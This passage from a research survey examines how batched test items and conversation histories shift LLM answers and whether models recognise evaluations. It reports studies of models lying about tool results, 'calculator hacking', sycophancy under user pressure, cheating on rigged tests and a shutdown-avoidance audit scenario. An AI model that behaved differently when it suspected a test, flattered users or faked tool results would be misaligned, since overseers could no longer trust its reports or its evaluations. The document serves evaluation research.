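A forced answer may be one the model would almost never give. Kang dealt with this in July 2026 by combining forced answers with the model's own probabilities. The model first receives question A, and the researcher records the probability of each answer. The conversation then continues in two branches, one with a yes in the model's turn and one with a no, and the model receives question B in both. The overall chance of a yes to B is

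P(A yes) × P(B yes after A yes) + P(A no) × P(B yes after A no)

The difference between the branches shows the effect of the earlier answer. The weighted sum shows how much this effect matters in practice, because answers the model hardly ever gives get very little weight. Kang then repeated the procedure with B first.

The audit takes its main test from opinion polls. In the Clinton–Gore poll, changing the order of the questions moved the two men's ratings by seven or eight points, but the share of respondents who trusted only one of them was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Psychologists had used a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory to predict that these shares would match, and they found an approximate match in 72 datasets. This prediction is called the QQ (quantum question) equality.

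Kang proved that simple copying also satisfies the equality, so passing the test does not identify a mechanism. If the only link between answers were that respondents copied their previous answer 40% of the time, a rate that roughly reproduces the ratings, 30% of them would have trusted just one of the men. The real figure was lower, presumably because people who trusted one tended to trust the other, whichever came first. This is the same block artefact, with groups of voters in place of blocks of comments.

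The equality can also hold when order matters a lot. In one order, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was nearly certain to answer no to both questions in a pair. In the other order, it had a 39% chance of answering yes to both and a 61% chance of answering no to both. Its two answers always agreed, whichever question came first, so the equality held.

Of the 18 pairs that Kang tested, 5 satisfied the equality to within two percentage points. The 13 failures are weaker evidence than usual of a mechanism that breaks the equality, such as copying a yes more often than a no, because 17 of the 18 pairs were "saturated", meaning that one answer had a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. When the model is this certain, its answers to a pair almost always agree or almost always disagree, and a single reversed answer can move the result from one extreme to the other. Copying, contrast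 and a preference for a certain letter could all reverse an answer. They would lead to different intermediate rates, but this model produced few intermediate rates to compare.

The choice of letter for each answer affected the results. For 13 of the pairs, Kang labelled the answers A and B and ran each pair with both assignments. For one pair from a 1997 survey, the difference in disagreement between the two orders was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 represents neither result. For 4 of the 13 pairs, the model passed with one assignment and failed with the other. Asking the model to play a survey respondent changed many of the results but hardly reduced the saturation.

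Kang kept the meanings of A and B fixed throughout each conversation, so a model that repeated the letter A also repeated its meaning. Zhang and Alais separated the response from its meaning in a second experiment with people. A cue after each patch showed which mouse button meant which tilt, and this assignment changed at random from trial to trial. Participants tended to repeat the tilt they had last reported but to switch buttons. When the assignment stayed fixed, the two tendencies partly cancelled out, and the average effect of the previous trial was not significant. An evaluator could change the meanings of A and B from one item to the next to see whether a model repeats its judgements or only its letters.

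### The B-score

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, measured the effect of history with a single repeated question. They asked it 30 times in separate conversations and then 30 times in a row in one conversation, and shuffled the answer options each time. The B-score of an answer a is the difference between its two frequencies:

B(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

In separate conversations, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time when asked for a random digit. When it could see its earlier answers, it chose each digit about 10% of the time. The B-score of 7 was therefore about +0.6. A positive score means the model gives an answer less often when it can see its earlier answers, and a negative score means more often.

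Vo and colleagues tested eight models, all since replaced by newer ones, on 36 questions. For each question, they calculated the score of the answer the model chose most often in separate conversations. The average score was +0.41 for questions that asked for a random choice and +0.27 for those that asked for a preference. For questions with a correct answer, they calculated the score only when the model's most common answer was wrong, and the average was +0.15 on hard questions and +0.06 on easy ones.

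Some of this would occur even if earlier answers had no effect, because Vo and colleagues scored whichever answer was most frequent. If a model chose among four options completely at random, the most frequent one in 30 tries would have a share of about 34% on average. In a new set of 30 tries, that same option would average 25%, giving a B-score of +0.09. That is far too small to explain +0.41, but it could account for a good part of the smaller scores.

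Vo and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of a bias that the model corrects when its earlier answers are in context. This interpretation is reasonable for random digits, although repeating the question may also suggest that the user wants a different digit each time. Either way, the pattern is a form of repulsion.

The B-score is less useful as a general measure of dependence. A model that picks heads or tails at random in separate conversations but alternates between them in a long one would score zero, although every answer after the first depends on the one before. A score of zero is also ambiguous when a model always gives the same answer. GPT-4o chose Biden over Trump in separate conversations and throughout the long one, which Vo and colleagues take as a sign of a genuine preference, but the score would be the same if the model had chosen Biden once in the long conversation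 and then copied that answer. Because the question never changes, the B-score also cannot show how the answer to one item affects the answer to a different one.

### Five tests of batch independence

In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 systems that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Each case has a short document, such as a customer's email, and 8 to 12 questions about it. Feng changed the batch in five ways and checked whether the probabilities stayed the same. For a yes-or-no question, a system passed if the probability of yes moved by no more than 0.05.

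Nineteen systems passed every test. The table shows how many of the 24 tests of each kind the other two passed.

| Change to the batch | OpenThai-SystemOne | Bespoke-Nimble-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question alone | 20 | 21 |
| Reverse the order of the questions | 3 | 1 |
| Ask the same question twice | 16 | 24 |
| Replace the other questions | 22 | 22 |
| Use only the first 2, 5 or 10 questions | 24 | 14 |

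The failures match how each system processes a batch. OpenThai-SystemOne puts the document and all the questions into one sequence, and each answer can depend only on what comes earlier. Adding questions at the end therefore doesn't change the existing answers, but the second copy of a repeated question can get a different answer because the first copy comes before it. Bespoke-Nimble-9B scores each question in its own prompt, which also lists all the others. Its answers can depend on later questions as well as earlier ones, so they do change when questions are added at the end. Two copies of a question get the same answer because their prompts are almost identical.

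The low pass rates for reversal exaggerate the difference between the tests, because a reversed batch passes only if every answer in it stays within the limit, while the test of a question alone checks one answer. OpenThai-SystemOne passed 83% of the tests with one question. If each of nine questions independently had the same chance of passing, all nine would pass about 19% of the time, not far from the 3 of the 24 reversed batches that it passed. Bespoke-Nimble-9B did worse than this calculation predicts, and in its worst case reversal moved an answer by more than 0.9.

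The 19 systems that passed process each question separately, so the other questions can't affect the answer. Their results don't show how chat models would do, because chat models normally take the whole batch as input and Feng did not test any. Passing also doesn't show good judgement. A dummy system that ignored the document and gave every answer the same probability passed all five tests, while Bespoke-Nimble-9B was among the most accurate systems in the comparison. The two failures aren't evidence that earlier answers influenced later ones either, because Feng describes both systems as receiving the other questions but not their own earlier verdicts.

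### Noise, clusters and ceilings

Before attributing a change in answers to the batch, an evaluator needs to know how much the answers vary without a batch. Feng sent some requests three times. The systems running on Feng's own hardware returned identical probabilities each time. Of five systems running on outside servers, two returned probabilities that varied by an average of 0.002 and 0.010, below the limit of 0.05.

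Chat models usually sample their answers, which adds much more noise. If the probability of a yes is p, two answers to the same prompt differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability p, two isolated answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.9. A count of answers that change between isolation and the batch therefore means little until the evaluator has also counted the differences between two sets of isolated answers.

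Reading the probabilities directly avoids sampling noise, but the evaluator should check that they match what the model writes. For a few items, Kang compared them with 200 sampled pairs of answers in each order. The samples came from hardware batches of 64, and Kang later found that large hardware batches could distort the output on a newer version of the software. Repeating the checks one sequence at a time led to the same conclusions.

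Detecting small effects requires many answers. If about half of the answers are yes, the standard error of G is roughly 1/√N for N pairs of independent answers. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±6 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 10,000 pairs.

This formula understates the uncertainty when the pairs come from a few long batches, because answers in the same batch share a context. A common solution is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole batches at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results reflects differences between batches. Feng resampled whole cases for the same reason, and *Written Once, Read Differently* resampled entities such as chess or penguins. If the same items appear in many batches, the evaluator should allow for differences between items too.

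Testing many models, items and distances between answers also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Kang used in the sampling checks, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. This becomes very strict with many tests, so it helps to choose one main comparison in advance, such as the effect of the previous answer.

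Zhang and Alais tested each of their 29 participants separately by comparing the real sequence with 10,000 shuffles. They chose the direction of each test after seeing the sign of the effect, which doubles the rate of false alarms, so at a nominal 5% level about three participants should have had a significant result by chance. Two participants had a significant effect of earlier patches, which is no evidence of an effect. Seventeen had a significant effect of earlier answers, 10 with attraction and 7 with repulsion. The average over all participants was close to zero, so an evaluator who reported only the average across several models could miss strong dependence in opposite directions.

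Ceiling effects can also hide dependence. An item that gets a yes 99.9% of the time in isolation can't get a yes noticeably more often after a previous yes. If half of the items are like this, a 20-point effect on the others averages 10 points across the batch. An evaluator could look for items with isolated yes-rates between about 20% and 80% and study those separately. The evaluator should select the items using one set of isolated answers and compare the batch answers with a fresh set. Otherwise, some items will qualify only by chance, and when their yes-rates return to normal in the batch, the change will look like an effect of the other items.

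## Histories in tests and in deployment

These measurements were made on histories that an evaluator built. A dependence found in a batch is most informative about deployment if real users create similar histories. In a typical test batch, all the items have the same form, no item refers to another, and the model's answers don't affect the next item.

### What comes before a message in real use

Many real conversations have almost no history. In WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of chatbot conversations, the median length is two messages, one from the user and one from the model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected longer conversations for *ThoughtTrace* by asking 1,058 people to work on two tasks of their own choice for up to ten minutes each. The median conversation had eight messages. About a quarter of the user messages opened a conversation. Of the rest, 76%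 extended or built on the earlier task and 17% were completely new requests.

WildChat's users seem to change the subject more often. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the user messages in its multi-turn conversations. New requests made up 55% of the messages after the first, although this category also included substantial rewordings of the original request. Another 36% asked the model to try again and gave it some feedback. After the fifth turn, such messages made up 83% of user messages. Praise was rare, at 1.25% of all messages. A test batch contains no such reactions, because the evaluator has usually written all the items before the model answers the first one.

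Some real conversations resemble a batch, so a list of self-contained questions is not unrealistic in itself. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied conversations of five to ten exchanges in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* and found that 36.4% of user messages made sense without any of the earlier ones. They also read 50 conversations and noticed three common patterns: users supplied a text and asked questions about it, corrected a piece of work step by step, or asked a string of loosely related, separate questions.

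### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Instead of imitating real histories, an evaluator can reuse them. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to do this, called deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
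2. The new model writes a reply. The earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. A grading model counts how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

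One of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked was lying about tools, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5.2 did this in about 65 of every 100,000 replies in deployment. When GPT-5.4 replied in GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 198 per 100,000. After GPT-5.4's release, its rate in deployment was 207 per 100,000.

The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.4 and retrospectively analyzed two earlier releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. For comparison, they used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor, one would expect it to misbehave more in deployment too.

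Across all three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, deployment simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and Challenging Prompts in 2 of 4.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. The models' failure rate on those prompts was 0.0% every time, so the comparison predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without that category, deployment simulation would score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. Thirteen cases are too few to say how much better deployment simulation does.

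OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the forecast rates, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. However, it was hard to improve on a very simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than this simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but a preregistered test over all 20 categories showed no advantage (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, and for those the simulation mostly added error.

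The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

### Whether an older model's replies distort the forecast

Deployment simulation gives the new model a conversation in which the earlier replies, presented as its own, came from its predecessor. This could matter a great deal if models tend to continue whatever they find in their own turns.

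Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 also reply in its own conversations. The model and the simulation were the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from the conversations. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had otherwise matched deployment perfectly. The biggest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulated setup and the real one.

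This suggests that old conversations can be reused. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and replies from a very different model might have a larger effect. The two sets of conversations also differed in users and dates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the old model's replies.

The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot capture how a new model's behaviour affects what users write next. For example, users may become impatient and write differently if the model asks for confirmation too often. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI says its experiments also could not measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial testing for such risks.

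### Whether the replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues compared transcripts of real conversations, replayed conversations, and traditional evaluations of coding, mathematics and alignment. GPT-5.2 produced the replies in all three, so differences between transcript writers were less likely to distort the comparison. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as real use or evaluation, and other graders read the model's reasoning.

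| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The classifier's reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The real conversations it wrongly flagged as tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

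The replayed conversations had originally been with GPT-5.2 itself, so the comparison does not show whether a newer model would notice that an older one had written its earlier replies. It is also weak evidence on whether a series of items reveals a test, because the traditional evaluations differed from real use in content and purpose as well as history. A single problem from a mathematics competition, for example, looks like a test even with nothing before it.

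### Simulating the tools

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay because their history includes the results of tool calls, sometimes hundreds of them. Those results depend on files and online services that may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the evaluation is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model make up the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real ending of a session next to a simulated one and asked it to identify the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulator was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services, the figure rose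 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A convincing ending does not guarantee an accurate forecast, but when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with these aids, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old conversations at about the rate seen in deployment, although the behaviour was new with that model.

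The method's errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools as for the other categories. WildChat has little of the history that such behaviour depends on. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their replies. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, for the 11 models that appeared in both. In Petri, an AI auditor invents a scenario and plays the user over many turns. Although the histories were very different, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality more than a tendency towards serious misbehaviour. Artificial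 histories may therefore be adequate for ranking models even if they are of little use for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

### How real an audit looks

Petri's auditor normally has to invent everything the model sees, including the codebase. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well this works by pairing each audit transcript with real ones. For each pair, a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to say which transcript was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picked the audit, so 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

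In the main experiment, the auditor asked a model to fix a bug so that a failing test would pass, and told it not to change the tests. The test contained a condition that no correct code could meet, so the model could either report the problem or cheat. The average win rate was 4.6% with the standard auditor and 32.8% with an auditor that could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

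Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the less realistic audits had been hiding bad behaviour. The result doesn't rule this out, because the judge still identified the real transcript about two-thirds of the time. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might still have recognised most of the more realistic audits.

A realistic setting does not help much when the request is extraordinary. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real resources. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real harmful requests from WildChat for tests when it compared them with ordinary coding sessions. Kissane and colleagues had only 25 to 30 real transcripts in each comparison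 set, so the win rates would probably change with a broader sample.

### Pressure from a user

Real users object, insist and ask again, and this can change a model's answers. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FIGS*, a test of sycophancy in longer conversations. A language model plays a user who wants a particular answer. It sends five messages, adapting each one to the previous reply. In one illustration, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately. If the model says that this is unproven, the team lead might answer, "I need you to take my side."

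Eight recent models went through 390 such scenarios. Under an ordinary system prompt, the share of conversations with a sycophantic reply ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For each failure, a judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. In 94% of cases, that sentence came after the first reply:

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cited failures | 6% | 17% | 20% | 26% | 31% |

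If failures were equally likely in each of the five replies, 80% would come after the first, so the 94% is less striking than it sounds. The judge also quoted the clearest failure, which is not always the earliest. Still, the share rises with every reply, and a test with only one reply would have missed most of these failures.

The timing of a failure depends on its kind. Only 2% of the cited failures in which the model gave way to pressure were in its first reply, when the user had had little chance to apply any, compared with 17% of those in which the model's initial judgement already favoured the user.

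A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced failure rates, to between 0.8% and 22.3%. The remaining failures were just as concentrated in the later replies.

### The pull of the model's own answers

When the model writes its fifth reply, the context contains its four earlier replies as well as the user's pressure. If the model has conceded that the delay "may have been deliberate", it might go further in the next reply because the user insists, or because it is continuing from its own concession. The simulated user also had instructions to exploit partial concessions. An earlier answer can therefore affect a later one by staying in the context and by changing what the user says next. In a batch with fixed items, it can do so only by staying in the context.

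Huang and colleagues found signs of such a pull where users were not pressing for a particular answer. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked to use t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code that was wrong for t-SNE. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. A judge found this kind of contamination in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In the most common form, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had asked for something else.

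To see whether any long history would have the same effect, Huang and colleagues took the 96 replies with the three most common kinds of contamination, replaced all the earlier model replies with unrelated text of equal length, and generated new answers. The judge found no contamination in the new answers. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text".

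The 96 out of 96 result is weaker than it looks, because an answer can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer in the history. Some of the flagged problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, and the researchers do not report that comparison.

A test in which the user reveals mathematics problems piece by piece provides better evidence. Models often guess at the missing information and then build on the guess. When Huang and colleagues removed the models' earlier replies but kept the user's messages, accuracy partly recovered, so the replies must have caused some of the errors.

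Removing all of the model's replies isn't a general solution, because users often refer back to them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) gives examples such as drafts and decisions that exist only in the model's turns.

An evaluator could separate the two influences by writing four versions of the team lead's conversation. The model's earlier reply either holds firm or concedes, and the user's follow-up either insists or asks a neutral question. The final answer should depend only on the follow-up if only the user's pressure matters, and mainly on the earlier reply if the model is mainly continuing from its own concession. Using the same follow-up after both earlier replies also prevents the user from reacting to the concession.

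### When the batch is the deployment

Asylum judges normally decide one case after another, and companies likewise use models to grade, moderate or sort items in batches. For these uses, a test that presents each item in isolation is artificial, because the model normally receives items in a batch.

Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) examined such a use in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*. They had three models, since replaced by newer ones, score how relevant passages were to a search query. One of the three collections came from a legal technology company and contained 100 legal queries. The table shows how well GPT-4o separated relevant from irrelevant passages when each query came with 90 passages. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100% is perfect.

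| Passages per request | Each passage scored once | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 30, shuffled | 20% | 36% |
| 90, shuffled | 14% | 29% |

Scoring passages in batches of 30 worked as well as scoring them one at a time when each passage was scored once, and clearly better when each was scored 15 times and the scores were averaged. Korikov and colleagues suggest that averaging helps more with batches because the other passages in the batch change each time, which makes the model's scores more varied. The other passages may also give the model something to compare a passage with.

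When a request contained 90 passages, the models gave relevant and irrelevant passages near the end almost the same scores. Smaller batches gave much more consistent scores and kept most of the gain in speed. In one comparison on legal search, Korikov and colleagues found that scoring passages one by one took 15.3 times as long as the best batched method.

An evaluator testing a system that scores items in batches should match the batches used in deployment, including their size, the order of the items and the usual mix of good and bad ones. If half the passages in a test are relevant, the model could apply a different standard than it would in a real search, where nearly all are irrelevant. If the system scores each item only once in deployment, the evaluator should do the same, because averaging over 15 shuffled batches would make the system look more reliable than it is.

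OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT left out requests that developers send through its programming interface, so they provide little evidence about this kind of work, but the same approach would suit it well. An evaluator could take batches that the old model has already processed, give them unchanged to the new model, and then run the same items again alongside different ones. If a comment stays online in one batch and is removed in another, the difference affects the people who posted and reported it, whether or not the model treated either batch as a possible test.

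## What sequential dependence can and cannot diagnose

If an evaluator finds that a batch changed a model's answers, those answers depend on their trial history. But the model may not have recognised the test, and even if it did, it may not behave differently in deployment.

The inference to recognition works only if dependence is more likely in a model that recognises the test than in one that doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. If R stands for recognition and D for dependence,

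P(R | D) / P(not R | D) = P(R) / P(not R) × P(D | R) / P(D | not R)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an evaluator starts with a 50% chance that a model has recognised the test. Dependence appears in 90% of cases with recognition and 70% without it. Finding dependence changes the odds of recognition to 9:7, a probability of 56%.

A more specific pattern could be much better evidence. For example, answers might become more flattering as batches grow, regardless of item order, and also when a single item is labeled as a test. If this pattern appears in 60% of cases with recognition and 15% of cases without it, observing the pattern raises the probability of recognition from 50% to 80%. Multiplying the odds by 9/7 as well would count dependence twice, because the pattern already includes it.

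The conclusion also depends on the evaluator's initial estimate. If the evaluator starts by giving recognition a probability of 10%, finding plain dependence raises it to 12.5%, and finding the specific pattern raises it to 31%.

Predicting deployment behaviour from a test result also requires an estimate of how often models that recognise a test behave differently because of it. If half do, an 80% chance that the model recognised the test means a 40% chance that recognition distorted the result.

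### How common dependence is without recognition

Nobody has measured the probabilities in this example, but 70% is probably too low for dependence without recognition. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, changing one earlier answer moved the probability of a later Yes by an average of at least 6 percentage points in each of the 22 models, including the three base models. If nearly every model shows some dependence, finding it hardly changes the odds of recognition.

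*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that order effects are unavoidable in models with causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. It also concludes that removing these effects exactly would take computing time that grows factorially with the number of items. The number of possible orders grows the same way: 10 items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and 25 items in about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

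"Necessity" seems too strong, since a particular model with causal masking could still learn to give earlier items no weight. Putting each item in its own context also stops items from influencing one another, without any averaging over orders. But the argument is still a reason to expect dependence in ordinary batches, whether or not the model suspects a test.

The form of the dependence may be more informative than its presence, but it also varies for reasons unrelated to tests. For example, Armstrong ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at normal precision and with its weights compressed to four bits. A first Yes made a second Yes more likely in 16% of question pairs at normal precision and 8% with compressed weights.

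### What each explanation predicts

An evaluator can learn more by changing the batch in ways that affect the possible causes differently. For each explanation, the table gives the simplest prediction about the difference between a batched answer and an isolated one.

| Change | Carried-over answers | Shifted standards | Position effects | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the earlier answers but keep the items | The later answer changes | Little change | No change | Little change |
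| Replace the other items with unrelated fillers | Weaker, unless the model copies any yes or no | Mostly disappears | No change | Weaker, unless the fillers also look like a test |
| Shuffle the order | The effect follows the preceding answers | Little change if the model sees all items at once | The effect stays with the position | The average shift stays about the same |
| Increase the batch size | May level off after a few answers | Grows until the model has enough to compare | Changes as new positions appear | Grows until the model is sure |
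| Label a lone item as a test | No shift | No shift | No shift | A shift like the one in the batch |

Flipping the earlier answers gives the clearest result because it usually barely changes how much the prompt looks like a test, though an absurd flipped answer, such as denying that chess is a game, could make the model suspicious. Recognizing the test could also strengthen carry-over, if a model that suspects a test tries harder to appear consistent. If flipping the earlier answers changes later ones, then the earlier answers matter, but recognition could still be part of the reason.

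Batch size alone is weak evidence of which explanation is right, because three of the four can produce an effect that grows with batch size and then levels off. Marks and Vollberg found that models rated wins and losses more proportionally when they had more amounts to compare, even though the prompt had already described the task as a study. An evaluator who looked only at batch size could easily have mistaken this for growing recognition that the task was artificial.

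Labeling a single item as part of a test shows whether knowing about the test is enough to change the answer, but not whether a batch of items changes answers in the same way. Salecha and colleagues found that naming a personality survey shifted GPT-4's answers to single statements about as much as showing it five statements did, but a batch could produce an equal shift by a different mechanism. A label can also affect an answer by suggesting a role or a style. A better control would add an equally specific label that doesn't imply an evaluation, such as "These statements come from a magazine article about personality."

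### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors. Here, the evaluator would present the same items either alone or in a batch, and under either a test-like or a deployment-like framing, which gives four conditions. The wording of each item and the instructions for answering it would stay the same in all four.

Keeping the content fixed is difficult. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared evaluation-like and realistic framings of the same tasks on one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B. The evaluation-like prompts lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds to more than a thousand characters, with limited or inconsistent gains in accuracy. In code repair, they improved the layout of the answer but not the repair itself.

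These prompts also asked the model to show its work, while the realistic ones often asked for only the answer. The model may therefore have reasoned at greater length because it was following that instruction. The factorial experiment should vary the framing, meaning who appears to be asking and why, but keep the requested format the same.

The evaluator also has to check that the framing changes what the model believes. Donnelly and colleagues' model marks its answers with a section sign when it believes it is being evaluated. They added different statements to its system prompt, and the table shows how often the sign appeared.

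| Prompts | No statement | Told it is in deployment | Told it is not under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

Telling the model that it was in deployment made almost no difference on exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues point out that someone can evaluate a model that is already in use. An experiment that relied on such a statement could therefore compare two conditions in which the model recognises the test equally often. Telling this model explicitly that it wasn't being evaluated worked much better, but real users rarely say that to a chatbot, and another model might find it suspicious.

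Whether the model recognises a test needs to be measured separately, preferably by asking in separate copies of the same prompts so that the question cannot affect the answer being studied. Donnelly and colleagues object that a separate question doesn't reveal what the model recognised in the original interaction. A probe avoids the question, but Devbunova found that probes can detect a benchmark's layout rather than its purpose, and a batch changes the layout. Using several measures is safer, especially if they have different weaknesses.

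The measures must also start far enough from their limits for a change to show. Heidari and colleagues gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers the lowest score for stated awareness, so a further reduction would be hard to detect. On MMLU, the sign was already almost universal, which left little room for an increase. Pilot runs should identify items that a model sometimes recognises as a test and sometimes doesn't.

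### The interaction that would support the inference

Suppose that the four conditions gave these invented results for requests that a model could reasonably answer or refuse:

| Framing | Presentation | Model recognises a test | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment-like | Isolated | 5% | 41% |
| Deployment-like | Batched | 15% | 48% |
| Test-like | Isolated | 30% | 46% |
| Test-like | Batched | 80% | 61% |

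Batching raises refusals by 7 points under the deployment-like framing and by 15 under the test-like one, an interaction of 8 points. It raises recognition by 10 and 50 points respectively, an interaction of 40 points.

If recognition causes the interaction, each additional point of recognition adds 8/40, or 0.2 points, to the refusal rate. Recognition then accounts for 2 of the 7 points under the deployment-like framing and 10 of the 15 under the test-like framing. The remaining 5 points under each framing must have another cause, such as carry-over. On the isolated items, the test-like framing raises recognition by 25 points and refusals by 5, which matches the rate of 0.2.

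Batching doesn't have to have a larger effect under the test-like framing. If that framing were so obvious that the model recognised every item as a test even when it appeared alone, a batch would give the model no further evidence, and batching would have a larger effect under the deployment-like framing. The evaluator should therefore measure recognition first and use it to predict where batching will change the answers.

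An interaction without a measure of recognition is weak evidence. Armstrong repeated the experiment on six models with different prompts, and the share of pairs in which a first Yes made a second Yes more likely often changed:

| Model | Survey, yes or no | Assistant, yes or no | Survey, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 62% | 46% |
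| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 59% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-27B (four-bit) | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48% | 46% | 33% |

Changing the role from survey respondent to assistant had a large effect on the first model and a moderate one on the next two. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral, replacing the yes-or-no questions with true-or-false statements mattered much more than changing the role, even though the prompt still described a survey. The way a model uses its earlier answers seems to be sensitive to wording in general, so the effect of changing the role may not come from leaving a test-like setting.

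The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction. A rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 50% to 67% both roughly double the odds, but the first is a rise of 2 percentage points and the second is a rise of 17. The evaluator should choose the scale in advance, or check that the conclusion holds on both.

Interactions also take a lot of data to measure. With refusal rates near 50% and n independent answers in each condition, the standard error of the interaction is about 1/√n. An interval of ±4 points around the 8-point interaction would take about 2,400 answers per condition, or 9,600 in total. If answers were batched and depended on one another, it would take more.

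### Why the experiment still needs deployment

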